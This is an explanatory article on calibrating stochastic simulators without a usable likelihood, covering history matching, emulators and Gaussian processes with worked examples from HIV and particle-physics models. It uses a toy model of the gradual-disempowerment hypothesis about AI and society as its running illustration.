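# Calibrating simulation models without a usable likelihood: history matching, approximate Bayesian computation and pattern-oriented modelling

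## What calibration is, and why some models cannot be fitted in the ordinary way

Calibration means adjusting a computer model's settings until its output agrees with observations. Epidemiologists, climate scientists, ecologists and economists all do it, usually with models too complicated to solve on paper. *Large Population Models* (2025) describes methods ranging from hand adjustment by people who know the field to statistical methods that also report how uncertain the settings remain. An uncalibrated model can still show that some behaviour is possible, but according to *Data assimilation with agent-based models using Markov chain sampling* (2022), it cannot support claims about the real world unless the modeller gives another convincing reason to think that the model resembles it.

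Many models cannot be calibrated in the ordinary way, because the necessary calculation is too large for any computer or because there are too few observations. Models of whole societies tend to have both problems.

### The basic terms

A simulator is a computer model that turns parameter values into simulated outcomes. For example, a traffic engineer might enter the number of cars in a town centre and the timing of the lights into a program that returns the length of the queues. A parameter is a number the engineer has to set before the program will run, such as the seconds an average driver takes to move off when the light turns green. Parameter space is the set of all combinations of parameter values under consideration.

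Many simulators are stochastic, meaning that they draw random numbers as they run, so two runs with the same parameters give different output. Agent-based models, which simulate many individual agents and their interactions, are usually stochastic. In *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, Srikrishnan and Keller (2018) ran an agent-based model of a flood-prone town a hundred times with the same parameters, and the number of empty houses changed over time in very different ways from run to run.

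The likelihood is the probability of the observed data given the model and its parameter values. Suppose a coin comes up heads seven times in ten tosses. A fair coin does that with probability 11.7%, so its likelihood is 11.7%. The likelihood of a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time is 26.7%.

The prior is the probability distribution over parameter values before anyone takes the data into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. If the coin came from a drawer of half fair and half bent coins, the prior probability is 50% for each type. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives a posterior probability of about 69% that the coin is bent. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, which is Bayes' theorem.

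Model discrepancy is the gap between the simulator and reality that remains even at the best parameter values. For example, a phone app that predicts walking times from distance alone will get hilly streets wrong whatever walking speed its designers choose. *ABC of the future* (Pesonen, Simola and colleagues, 2023), like many other papers in its field, uses "discrepancy" alone to mean the distance between simulated and observed data, which is a different quantity.

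### Why the likelihood of an agent-based model is out of reach

The coin has a formula for its likelihood, but a simulator generally does not. *Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference* (Brehmer, Louppe and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a Galton board, a toy in which a ball drops through rows of nails, bounces left or right at each row, and lands in a bin. An observer sees only the bin, and many paths end in the same one. With twenty rows of nails, 184,756 paths lead to the middle bin. If every nail sends the ball left with the same probability, a short formula gives the total probability of those paths. If the probability changes from nail to nail, that formula no longer applies and the probabilities of the paths have to be added up.

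Brehmer and colleagues treat that sum as intractable once the board is large. Strictly, a programmer could still compute it by working down the board one row at a time, because a ball's next bounce depends only on the nail it has reached. This shortcut no longer works if many balls fall together and collide, because the program then has to keep track of where all of them are at once.

*Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms for agent-based models of disease transmission* (Ju, Heng and Jacob, 2021) examines an epidemic model in which each of N people is either infected or not. At every step, an uninfected person falls ill with a probability that rises with the share of the population already ill, and an infected person recovers with a fixed probability. The only data are counts of reported cases, which miss some infections. Finding the probability of a count means adding up the probabilities of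 all the arrangements of sick and healthy people that could have produced it, and N people have 2^N arrangements. For fifty people, the case used in *Variational Inference with Agent-Based Models* (2016), that is about 1.1 quadrillion. Even if exactly ten of the fifty were known to be ill, there would be some 10.3 billion possible groups of ten, and if some people meet more neighbours than others, which ten are ill affects how many fall ill at the next step.

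If everybody is alike and equally likely to meet everybody else, only the number of infected people matters. The fifty people then have 51 possible states, and ordinary methods work. Ju and colleagues call these assumptions strong, and people build agent-based models to avoid making them.

"Intractable" therefore means that the likelihood exists but would take too much computation to evaluate. Better algorithms can sometimes make the calculation feasible. For an epidemic at a single moment, Ju and colleagues replace the 2^N operations with about N². For epidemics that unfold over time, they design particle filters, which carry a sample of possible populations forward and give more weight to those that agree with the data. But these methods depend on close knowledge of the model's inner workings, and a modeller whose simulator contains thousands of lines of economic and political rules can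 seldom count on finding a similar shortcut.

Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, state the problem for simulators in general. Write x for the data, θ for the parameters and z for everything that happens inside a run and that no observer records. Then

p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz,

an integral over every course that the program could have taken. The standard algorithms for Bayesian fitting, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores parameter space step by step and spends most of its time at plausible values, require this number at each value they try. They can do without the scaling constant in Bayes' theorem, as *GenSBI* (2026), a description of software for such problems, explains. They cannot do without the likelihood.

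### Scarce data are a separate problem

A faster computer does not help a modeller who has too few observations. Srikrishnan and Keller chose a model simple enough to have a usable likelihood, but they still ran short of information. In their imaginary riverside town, residents decide each year whether to abandon their homes. The chance that they leave depends on how often floods have struck in the past ten years and, in a fuller version with four parameters, on the share of neighbouring plots that are empty. Srikrishnan and Keller generated artificial records from the fuller version using known parameter values, then checked how much the records revealed about those values. Records of twenty-five houses were not enough to constrain the four parameters, even over fifty years. Adding houses generally helped more than adding years.

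They also tried calibrating to the yearly total of empty houses instead of the house-by-house record. With a hundred houses and fifty years of totals, the posterior for the effect of floods stayed close to the prior, so they learned little about it from the data. Modellers often have only totals. Health agencies typically publish totals to protect privacy, as *Considerations in Bayesian agent-based modeling for the analysis of COVID-19 data* (2022) observes, and historians of the nineteenth century rarely have more detailed records.

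Changes in one parameter could also offset changes in another. The flood effect and the neighbour effect had a posterior correlation of −0.66, because a town whose residents worry less about floods but copy their neighbours more produces much the same record. When Srikrishnan and Keller fitted the three-parameter version, which has no neighbour effect, calibration compensated by raising the sensitivity to floods, and the fitted model overestimated the number of empty houses in later years. Model discrepancy had distorted a parameter estimate, a difficulty that any full Bayesian calibration has to face. These problems arose with clean artificial data, so a modeller with real records should expect worse.

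### The application: gradual disempowerment

Both problems are severe for a hypothesis about artificial intelligence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without AI systems suddenly seizing power. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. AI that fills those roles more cheaply would weaken both sources of influence. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to heed its citizens, as is already the case in some states that live off oil revenue.

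Governments regulate markets and culture influences governments, so the three systems can check one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels carry harmful influence just as well. They point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to sway both policy and public attitudes. They add that state support for people whom AI has put out of work can backfire, because those people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. So drift in one system feeds drift in the others, and they think the result could be effectively irreversible.

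The paper's appendix describes six links, one in each direction between each pair of the economy, culture and politics. Companies shape culture through advertising and media ownership, and politics through lobbying and donations. Governments act on the economy through law and taxation, and on culture through school curricula and public funding. Culture acts on politics through public opinion, and on the economy through what people buy and which careers they choose. The appendix quantifies none of these links. The paper's few statistics, such as the roughly 60% of US national income that goes to labour, describe the present economy rather than the strength of any link.

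Each link therefore has an unknown coupling strength, a parameter that measures how much a change in one social system moves another. The conclusion depends on these strengths, because a disturbance in the economy would die away if the links were weak and grow if they were strong. A verbal argument that the links exist cannot establish which will happen. Other researchers have built quantitative models of AI-driven loss. Kulveit and colleagues include only one simplified model, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. It covers only labour and contains none of the six links.

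Even the signs of the couplings are disputed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that reinforces the danger and omits feedback that would hinder it, such as protest, political conflict and organised resistance. This is a little unfair, because the paper that presents the scenario has a section on checks and balances. But that section explains how the checks could fail, not how strong they would have to be to hold, so a narrower objection remains, which is that some of the couplings may be negative over part of their range.

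Researchers cannot fit a model of gradual disempowerment to an earlier case, because there is none. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even the most abhorrent regimes of the past relied on human beings, which left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. They also acknowledge that researchers lack external reference points for measuring how well a social system serves people. Present-day evidence is thin too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who appeared to follow complete scripts for personal decisions word for word, but that concerns individuals, not how influence passes from the economy to politics. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. The careers-advice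 organisation 80,000 Hours, which published *Gradual disempowerment*, says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are.

Only piecemeal evidence remains. Kulveit and colleagues recommend studying similar dynamics in past technological transitions, and an episode that lacks the full loop may still contain one of its links.

### A two-coupling example

A very small example makes it possible to compare the methods on the same numbers. Let E be the loss of human influence over the economy and P the loss of influence over politics, both in points on some agreed index. A shock d hits the economy directly. Each point of economic loss causes a points of political loss, and each point of political loss sends b points back:

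E = d + bP

P = aE

Putting the second equation into the first gives E = d + abE, and therefore

E = d / (1 − ab) and P = ad / (1 − ab).

With d = 10 points, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the product ab is 0.2, so E = 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 and P = 6.25. One can also follow the loop round by round. Ten points of economic loss cause five of political loss, which cause two more of economic loss, then one more of political loss, then 0.4 more of economic loss, and so on until the additions become negligible.

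This example is an illustration, not a model of any society. The numbers are invented, the equations contain nothing random, and culture and four of the six links are left out. The prior treats a and b as independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so every value in that range is equally plausible at the outset. With d fixed at 10, this prior alone gives E an average of about 16.4 and a roughly 15% chance of exceeding 20. The prior also rules out negative values, although the signs are disputed. If politics pushed back against economic loss, with b = −0.4, E would be only 8.3, but values with zero prior probability keep zero probability whatever the data show.

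Now suppose that researchers know d and measure E perfectly, at 12.5. They can work out that ab = 1 − 10/12.5 = 0.2, and nothing else. All of the following societies fit equally well:

| a (economy to politics) | b (politics to economy) | E | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 3.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 10 |

Measuring E again, however precisely, would not separate them. One measurement of P would, since a = P/E = 0.5 and b = (E − d)/P = 0.4. With a measurement error of known size, the likelihood is a one-line formula, so the only difficulty in this example is the shortage of data. The example also has an exact answer against which to judge an approximate one.

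### What each method takes in and gives out

- History matching takes in observed targets, with allowances for measurement error and model discrepancy, and gives out the region of parameter space that the targets have not ruled out.
- An emulator takes in a limited number of simulator runs and gives out fast predictions, each with its uncertainty, for parameter values that nobody has tried.
- Full Bayesian calibration takes in a prior, a likelihood or a stand-in for it, and a statistical description of the model discrepancy, and gives out a posterior.
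- Approximate Bayesian computation takes in a prior, a simulator, summary statistics (numbers that stand for the full data) and a tolerance, and gives out the parameter values whose simulations came close enough to the observations, as a sample from an approximate posterior.
- Pattern-oriented modelling takes in several observed patterns, often at different scales, and gives out the parameter values and model versions that reproduce all of them together.
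- Structured expert judgement takes in the estimates of several specialists, often with a check of their accuracy on questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and gives out a probability distribution for a quantity that no data can inform.

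## History matching: ruling out parameter values in waves

History matching discards the parameter values that could not plausibly have produced the data and keeps the rest, whereas most calibration looks for the values that fit best. *Bayesian emulation and history matching of JUNE*, which applies the method to an epidemic simulator, lists two questions for it to answer: whether any parameter values give an acceptable match and, if so, what the full set of them is. A single good fit is not enough for prediction. In the two-coupling example, a forecaster who found only one of the four societies that fitted would not have known how widely their political losses differed.

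The name "history matching" comes from the oil industry, where engineers adjust a simulated reservoir until it reproduces the recorded history of the wells. Craig, Goldstein, Seheult and Smith developed a statistical version in papers published in 1996 and 1997, and in 2010 Vernon, Goldstein and Bower applied it to a simulator of galaxy formation. *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models* lists later uses in epidemiology, climate science and traffic modelling.

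### The procedure

The steps below follow MUCM's *Thread*, a guide from a British research project on uncertainty in computer models.

1. Choose the simulator outputs to compare with observations.
2. For each one, state how large the measurement error and the model discrepancy could be.
3. Run the simulator at points spread evenly over parameter space, and fit an emulator, the fast statistical stand-in, to the results.
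4. Use the emulator to compute the implausibility at a very large number of points.
5. Discard every point whose implausibility exceeds a cutoff, usually 3.
6. Run the simulator again at points spread over what is left, fit a new emulator there, and repeat from step 4.

Each round is a wave. The implausibility of a parameter value x is

I(x) = |z − m(x)| / √(V_em(x) + V_disc + V_obs),

where z is the observation, m(x) is the emulator's prediction, and the three variances (squared standard deviations) belong to the emulator, the model discrepancy and the observation. The variances add up because the method treats the three errors as independent. A stochastic simulator needs a fourth variance for the differences between runs with the same parameters.

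A high implausibility means that the prediction misses the observation by more than the stated uncertainties can explain. Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* that a low implausibility can mean either a close match or a large uncertainty, so they describe the surviving points only as "non-implausible".

Later waves rule out more parameter values because the emulator improves. The simulator usually behaves more simply over a small region than over a large one, and the new runs lie closer together. Both reduce the emulator's variance, which shrinks the denominator of the implausibility measure, so points that survived the first wave can fail the second.

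The modeller does not need to use every output from the start. Failing to match one output is enough to rule out a point, so outputs that are hard to emulate can wait for a later wave. But a point wrongly discarded in one wave is not reconsidered in later ones, so Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, advise starting with the largest uncertainties the modeller considers plausible. The modeller can reduce them at the end and see which other points are ruled out, but increasing them means starting again.

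### Why the cutoff is three

The cutoff of 3 comes from a result that Pukelsheim published in 1994. If a continuous distribution has a single peak, at least 95% of its probability lies within three standard deviations of its mean. The figure is 99.7% for a normal distribution, but the rule also holds for lopsided ones. So the right parameter value will have an implausibility below 3 at least 95% of the time, provided the errors have one peak and the modeller has stated their variances correctly. An archive that either recorded a riot in full or lost all trace of it would produce errors with two peaks. In that case, by Chebyshev's inequality, up to one ninth of the probability could lie outside three standard deviations.

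With several outputs, modellers usually compute an implausibility for each and use the largest. The right parameter value must then pass every test, so the risk of wrongly ruling it out grows with the number of outputs. If eighteen outputs have independent errors and the right value has a 5% chance of failing on each, it has about a 60% chance of failing on at least one. If the errors are normal and the cutoff is three standard deviations, that chance is about 5%.

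One remedy is to use the second- or third-highest implausibility, as Vernon, Goldstein and Bower did with a galaxy simulation. According to Nuclear TALENT's *Iterative history matching*, lecture notes for nuclear physicists, this stops a misjudged variance from wrongly excluding a parameter value.

### When to stop, and what an empty region means

MUCM's main rule is to stop when the emulator's variance is far smaller than the discrepancy and observation variances, because further runs can then change little. A modeller may also stop when the computing budget runs out, when a new wave barely shrinks the region, or when enough simulator runs match the data.

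Sometimes a wave rules out every parameter value. If the emulator is sound, this means that no value reproduces the observations within the stated uncertainties, so either the simulator lacks something important or one of those uncertainties is too small. MUCM recommends history matching before any more detailed calibration partly because a Bayesian calibration will return a posterior even when no parameter value fits.

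An empty region can also be a false alarm. Xu, Williamson and colleagues (2023), in *Feature calibration for computer models*, describe cases in which the region empties even though acceptable values exist. This can happen when modellers compress a large output, such as a map, into a few numbers that cannot represent the real observations.

### The two-coupling example

In the example, E = 10 / (1 − ab), the observed E is 12.5, and a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for the observation, 1.5 for the discrepancy and 0.5 for the emulator. A one-line formula doesn't need an emulator, but including emulator error makes the example more like a real case. The combined variance is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5, which gives a standard deviation of 1.87. Three times that is 5.61, so the cutoff discards any society with E above 12.5 + 5.61 = 18.11. The lower limit,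 6.89, discards nothing, because E is never below 10 in this model.

E exceeds 18.11 when ab exceeds 1 − 10/18.11 = 0.448. The share of the unit square in which ab exceeds c is 1 − c + c ln c, which gives 1 − 0.448 − 0.360 = 0.192, so one measurement of the economy has ruled out about 19% of parameter space.

The observation P = 6.25, with the same three uncertainties, adds a second test. Since P = aE, the cutoff keeps societies with P between 0.64 and 11.86. The lower limit rules out values of a below about 0.06, another 6% of the square, because so weak a link from economy to politics would cause almost no political loss. The upper limit rules out a little under 6% that had passed the first test. A point must pass both tests, so together they rule out about 31% of the square.

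In the remaining 69%, b can still be zero. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, E is 10 and P is 5, and the larger of the two implausibilities is only 1.34. But ab can also be almost 0.45, in which case the loop adds about 80% to the original shock. Two observations, each with an error of a point or two, are not enough to establish whether political loss feeds back into the economy at all.

More waves would not help, because even a perfect emulator would only raise the share that E alone excludes from 19.2% to 19.7%. MUCM's stopping rule therefore applies after the first wave.

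If E had been 4, history matching would have ruled out the whole square, because the smallest loss the model allows is 10, which has an implausibility of 6 / 1.87 = 3.2. The most likely reason for such a mismatch is that the model has no way for politics to counteract economic loss. If b could be negative, a = 1 and b = −1 would give E = 5 and an implausibility of about 0.5. But a modeller who had set the discrepancy at 1.7 instead of 1.5 would have kept a small part of the square near ab = 0, and might never have noticed that one of the model's links had the wrong sign.

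### Who sets the discrepancy

The people who made the measurement can often supply the observation error, and fitting the emulator gives its variance. Someone has to judge the discrepancy, which is how wrong the model is. The table shows how much depends on this judgement when E is the only observation and the other two uncertainties stay the same.

| Discrepancy (standard deviation) | Discards E above | Discards ab above | Share of the square discarded |
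|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 0.37 | 26% |
| 1.5 | 18.1 | 0.45 | 19% |
| 3 | 22.1 | 0.55 | 12% |

A modeller who claims that the model is perfect appears to learn more from the same observation. Here the extra knowledge is all reassuring, because the additional points ruled out are strong couplings. Societies with E of 20 or more, which had a 15% chance under the prior, are all ruled out if the discrepancy is 1.5, but some survive if it is 2.3. Someone could therefore make gradual disempowerment look like a minor risk by overstating the model's accuracy, or keep the worst cases open by insisting that the model is poor.

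Published studies have no settled way of choosing the size of the model discrepancy. Andrianakis and colleagues say that experts on the model should ideally estimate it from the model's known defects, but in their own study they used 10% of the variance of the simulator's output and called the choice illustrative. Iskauskas and colleagues used 1% to 3% of the size of each observation and admit that the figure is hard to derive. In *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility*, the discrepancy variance is about five times the observation variance in one test case and about a fiftieth of it in the other, and a single wave left 28% of parameter space not ruled out.

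For a model of society, the discrepancy would be larger and the grounds for choosing it weaker. It would help to set the discrepancy before anyone sees which parameter values it excludes, preferably by asking people who did not build the model. It would also help to publish the results for several discrepancy values, as in the table.

### HIV in Uganda

The HIV study by Andrianakis and colleagues is a good test of the method because its simulator, Mukwano, has many of the features that make social models hard to calibrate. Mukwano follows individuals as they form and end sexual partnerships and pass on HIV. It is stochastic, and one run took between ten minutes and three hours. Earlier users had adjusted it by eye.

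The team varied 22 inputs, such as the share of men in a high-activity group and the rate at which people found partners in each of three periods. The 18 targets, nearly all from surveys of villages in south-west Uganda, were two population sizes, six figures for HIV prevalence among men and women in 1992, 2001 and 2007, and ten measures of partnerships. Each target was a range, such as 8.4% to 11.2% for male prevalence in 1992.

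For the first wave, the team ran the simulator a hundred times at each of 220 points to train the emulators. An emulator took about a ten-thousandth of a second per prediction. The team estimated that checking the same sample of parameter values with the simulator would have taken around a thousand years. The emulators for HIV prevalence in 2007 failed their accuracy checks, so the team left those two targets out of the first wave and added them later. From the fourth wave, a point also had to pass a test on its second-highest implausibility and another on all the outputs together.

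After nine waves, the surviving region was a hundred billion times smaller than the original parameter space. The team then ran the simulator at 500 new points from that region, and 65% of these runs matched all 18 targets. The first wave's runs had missed the HIV targets entirely.

Spread evenly over 22 inputs, a reduction by a factor of 10^11 cuts the range of each one only to about a third. The actual reduction was uneven, and when the team drew an approximate posterior from the surviving region, nine of the 22 inputs were still about equally plausible across their whole original range. Much of the constraint was on combinations of inputs. For instance, the more men belonged to the high-activity group, the more slowly its members had to find new partners. A model of AI and society would probably have the same trouble with its coupling strengths, and far fewer than 18 good targets to constrain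 them.

Later studies have reduced the number of simulator runs needed and applied the method to larger models. In *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission*, Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2016) also emulated how the simulator's random variation changes with the parameter values, and needed 43% fewer runs. Andrianakis, McCreesh and colleagues (2017) history matched an HIV model with 96 inputs and 50 outputs in *Efficient History Matching of a High Dimensional Individual-Based HIV Transmission Model*.

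### Particle physics

Iskauskas and colleagues applied history matching to programs that simulate particle collisions. Physicists cannot calculate from first principles how quarks and gluons turn into the particles that detectors record, a stage called hadronisation, so they use models with adjustable parameters. The team calibrated two alternative models, Ahadic with 19 parameters and Pythia with 23, against 432 measurements from LEP, a former collider at CERN. Testing either model at only the corners of its parameter space would take over half a million runs.

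Because neighbouring measurements tend to move together, the team emulated only 50 to 70 of them in each wave. Across all waves they emulated 127 for Ahadic and 185 for Pythia, then checked the surviving runs against all 432. Most of those runs matched at least 390. A perfect score would be suspicious, because the team calculates that even the true values would have less than a 25% chance of falling inside the measurement ranges for all 29 quantities that the 432 measurements describe.

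The Ahadic match left about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ of the original volume after three waves, and the Pythia match left about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ after five. These rough figures come from a box drawn around 800 surviving points. They are equivalent to cutting each parameter's range to about two thirds for Ahadic and a little over a quarter for Pythia.

The team had set four stopping rules in advance:

- more than 90% of the emulated outputs have low emulator uncertainty;
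- a new wave removes less than 5% of the volume and leaves the range of outputs about the same;
- the region is empty;
- a large share of runs agree with about 400 of the 432 measurements.

Strictly, neither match satisfied any of them. The team stopped because both came close to satisfying several, and because one more wave would have removed only 23% of the remaining volume for Ahadic and 13% for Pythia. Stopping there seems reasonable, but it was a judgement made after seeing the results.

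Ahadic's surviving region was banana-shaped when plotted against two of the model's parameters, with a dense cluster of points at each end. A search for the single best fit would have ended in one cluster and could have missed the other, although both agree with the data. In a social model, two such clusters would be different explanations of the same history and might lead to different forecasts.

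### Patterns that arrive early or late

The implausibility formula compares simulated and observed values for the same place and year, which causes problems when a simulator produces the right event in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Xu and colleagues show this with a grid of ten rows and ten columns. An ocean current runs along the bottom row, so those ten cells contain 1 and the rest contain 0. A simulation with no current is wrong in ten cells. A simulation with the current one row too high is wrong in twenty, because it puts a current in ten cells that have none and misses the ten that do. Ordinary history matching therefore treats the simulation with no current as the better match.

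Simulations of history have the same problem. Suppose a country had unrest from 1847 to 1849, and a simulator produces three years of unrest starting in 1851. Compared with the record year by year, this simulator is wrong in six years, while one that never produces unrest is wrong in only three.

One remedy is to use the date of the peak as an output. If the observed peak is in 1848, the simulated one is in 1855 and the combined uncertainty is three years, the implausibility is 7/3, or about 2.3, and the parameter value is not ruled out. Climate modellers often use such single-number measures, but Xu and colleagues argue that they can be difficult to define and cannot fully capture a pattern that develops over space and time.

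Their alternative uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two complete outputs are. The squared distance between the observations z and a simulation f is then k(z, z) + k(f, f) − 2k(z, f). With a suitable kernel, a simulation can count as close to the observations even if a pattern in it is slightly displaced. Their kernel is a weighted mixture of the ordinary comparison and a more flexible one, so ordinary history matching is a special case.

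Few people could choose the settings of such a function directly, so the team derived them from an expert's decisions. They varied five parameters in a simplified version of a French climate model and produced 90 simulations of how a cloud layer develops over three days. The target was a much more detailed simulation of the same clouds rather than an observation. Frédéric Hourdin, a co-author who coordinates the development of the model's atmosphere, looked at pictures of the 90 runs, accepted 14 and rejected the rest. An algorithm then searched for the kernel settings and cutoff that best separated the accepted runs from the rejected ones, with more weight on keeping the accepted ones.

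Each of the three waves used 90 new runs and a new round of choices by the expert. The first wave left 57.8% of parameter space, the second 28.4% and the third 26.1%. The team stopped because the third wave had ruled out so little. The 14 runs the expert chose in the first wave were quite different from the 14 that were numerically closest to the target, so the ordinary method would have steered towards clouds that he considered wrong.

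In this version, the discrepancy is part of one person's sense of what looks right rather than a number that anyone can inspect, and the team lets that sense change from wave to wave as better simulations appear. Historians could use the same procedure, and several of them could sort the same pictures to show how far they disagree. They would still have to decide how late a simulated event can be and count as a match. If they accept an uprising that comes ten years late, they lose most of what its date could have shown about how quickly economic change affects politics.

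## Emulators: fast stand-ins for slow, random simulators

History matching tests millions of parameter values, but a slow simulator can run at only a few hundred or a few thousand of them. An emulator fitted to the inputs and outputs of those runs predicts the output at any other parameter setting, with a variance that measures how far off the prediction is likely to be. *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (Iskauskas, Vernon and colleagues, 2022) puts the time for one prediction at between a millionth and a hundredth of a second, a thousand to ten billion times faster than the simulators that emulators have replaced.

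*An overview of history matching with emulation and hmer*, a tutorial for the same software, recommends at least ten settings per parameter. A model with six unknown coupling strengths, one for each link between economy, culture and politics, would therefore need at least sixty settings.

Most emulators combine a regression that follows the broad trend of the output with a second term for local departures from it. Salter (2017), in *Uncertainty quantification for spatial field data using expensive computer models*, found that over several waves of history matching, emulators with the second term ruled out parameter space more accurately than regression alone, which some modellers argue is enough when the runs lie far apart.

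### A Gaussian process, step by step

The second term is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. Each simulator run narrows the set of likely curves.

In the two-coupling example with b = 0.4, E = 10 / (1 − 0.4a). Here this formula stands in for a slow simulator that researchers have time to run only twice. At a = 0 they get E = 10, and at a = 1 they get E = 16.67. They want to predict E at a = 0.5, where the true value is 12.5.

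1. **Mean function.** This is the best guess before any runs. Here it is a constant, m = 13, though it could be a sloping line.
2. **Covariance.** This function sets how closely the outputs at two settings move together. A common choice is k(a, a′) = s² exp(−(a − a′)² / 2ℓ²). With s² = 9, the standard deviation before any runs is 3 points everywhere.
3. **Length scale.** This is ℓ, the distance over which one run remains informative about its neighbours. With ℓ = 0.5, outputs half a unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, and outputs a full unit apart have a correlation of 0.14.
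4. **Nugget.** This is an extra variance for each run, added to the diagonal of the matrix K in the next step. It allows for random noise, or for inputs that the emulator leaves out. Here it is zero, so the predicted curve passes exactly through both runs.
5. **Predictive mean.** Let y be the list of outputs, K the covariances between the runs, and k the covariances between the runs and the new setting. The prediction is m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m). Each run gets a weight of 0.61 / (1 + 0.14) = 0.53, so the prediction is 13 + 0.53 × (−3 + 3.67) = 13.36.
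6. **Predictive variance.** This is s² − kᵀK⁻¹k, which comes to 3.17, a standard deviation of 1.78.

The prediction is too high by 0.86, or about half a standard deviation. The variance formula contains the positions of the runs but not their outputs, so a third run at a = 0.5 would cut the standard deviation at a = 0.25 from 1.27 to 0.40, whatever value of E it returned.

The length scale matters more than the prediction alone suggests:

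| Length scale | Predicted E at a = 0.5 | Standard deviation | Distance from the true value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.36 | 1.78 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 13.37 | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 13.34 | 0.13 | 6.4 |

All three emulators predict nearly the same E, but with a length scale of 2 the true value lies far beyond the usual cutoff of three standard deviations. That emulator could make history matching discard the right parameter value.

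Modellers normally estimate the length scale from the runs, but several length scales may fit a handful of runs about equally well. *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (Garbuno-Inigo, DiazDelaO and Zuev, 2020) therefore averages the predictions over many length scales, weighting each by how well it fits the runs.

### Bayes linear emulators

A Gaussian process assumes that the outputs at any group of settings follow a joint normal distribution, whereas a Bayes linear emulator needs only their means, variances and covariances. Both use the same formulas to update the prediction and the variance, so in the example a Bayes linear emulator would also return 13.36 and 1.78.

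The two versions allow a modeller to draw different conclusions from those numbers. Under the normal assumption, E has a 95% chance of lying between 9.9 and 16.8. The Bayes linear version does not specify the shape of the distribution. If the modeller assumes only that it has a single peak, the three-standard-deviation rule gives a probability of at least 95% for the range from 8.0 to 18.7. The Bayes linear version is enough for history matching, whose implausibility measure uses only means and variances, but full Bayesian calibration needs a complete distribution.

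Iskauskas and colleagues prefer the Bayes linear version because modellers often cannot justify a full distribution, and assuming one requires stricter checks. Their package fits a regression on the parameters, their squares and their products. It drops terms that explain little, and if this removes a parameter entirely, the nugget accounts for that parameter's effect. *Investigating Complex HPV Dynamics Using Emulation and History Matching* (2024) applies the package to a stochastic model of the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

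### Choosing the runs and checking the emulator

A regular grid wastes runs. With four parameters and three values of each, it takes 81 runs but covers only three values of any one parameter. A Latin hypercube of 50 runs divides every parameter's range into 50 slices and puts exactly one run in each slice, so it covers 50 values of each parameter. Many arrangements satisfy that rule, and modellers often choose a maximin design, which keeps the closest pair of points as far apart as possible.

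The modeller then compares the emulator with simulator runs that played no part in fitting it. If no runs are to spare, the modeller can leave out one training run at a time, refit, and predict the missing one. Iskauskas and colleagues recommend three checks:

- whether the simulator's output lies within about three standard deviations of the prediction;
- whether the standardised errors (output minus prediction, divided by the emulator's standard deviation) scatter around zero. Many errors above 3 point to a conflict between emulator and simulator, and if all of them are below 1 the stated uncertainty may be too large or the emulator may be overfitted;
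- whether the emulator rules out any setting at which the simulator itself matches the data.

Wrongly discarding a parameter setting matters most, because later waves cannot restore it, whereas they can still remove a setting that the emulator wrongly kept. Poor predictions also matter less in parts of parameter space where the simulator's output is far from the observations.

### Random simulators: replicates and uneven noise

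One run of an agent-based model gives only a noisy measurement of the model's average output. Modellers use replicates, which are repeated runs at the same parameter setting, to separate the noise from the effect of the parameters.

Suppose that each run in the example has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The emulator's standard deviation for the average E then depends on how the researchers spend their runs:

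| Runs | Total | At a = 0 | At a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each at a = 0 and a = 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.92 |
| 25 each at a = 0 and a = 1 | 50 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| 1 each at a = 0, 0.5 and 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Forty-eight extra replicates hardly improve the prediction in the middle, while one run there halves its standard deviation. Replicates become more useful relative to new settings when there is more noise or when more settings are already covered. In *Replication or exploration?*, Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) add one run at a time, choosing the run that most reduces the emulator's variance averaged over parameter space. They show that replicating is better if the noise at every possible new setting exceeds a threshold that depends on the existing runs. The best single run may be a poor first choice when ten more are planned, so their procedure also looks several runs ahead.

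Replicates also save computing time. Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points. Binois and colleagues show that using the average of the replicates at each setting, with the noise adjusted to match, gives the same predictions as using every run, so the cubic part of the work depends only on the number of distinct settings. With 25 replicates at every setting, that part falls by a factor of 15,625.

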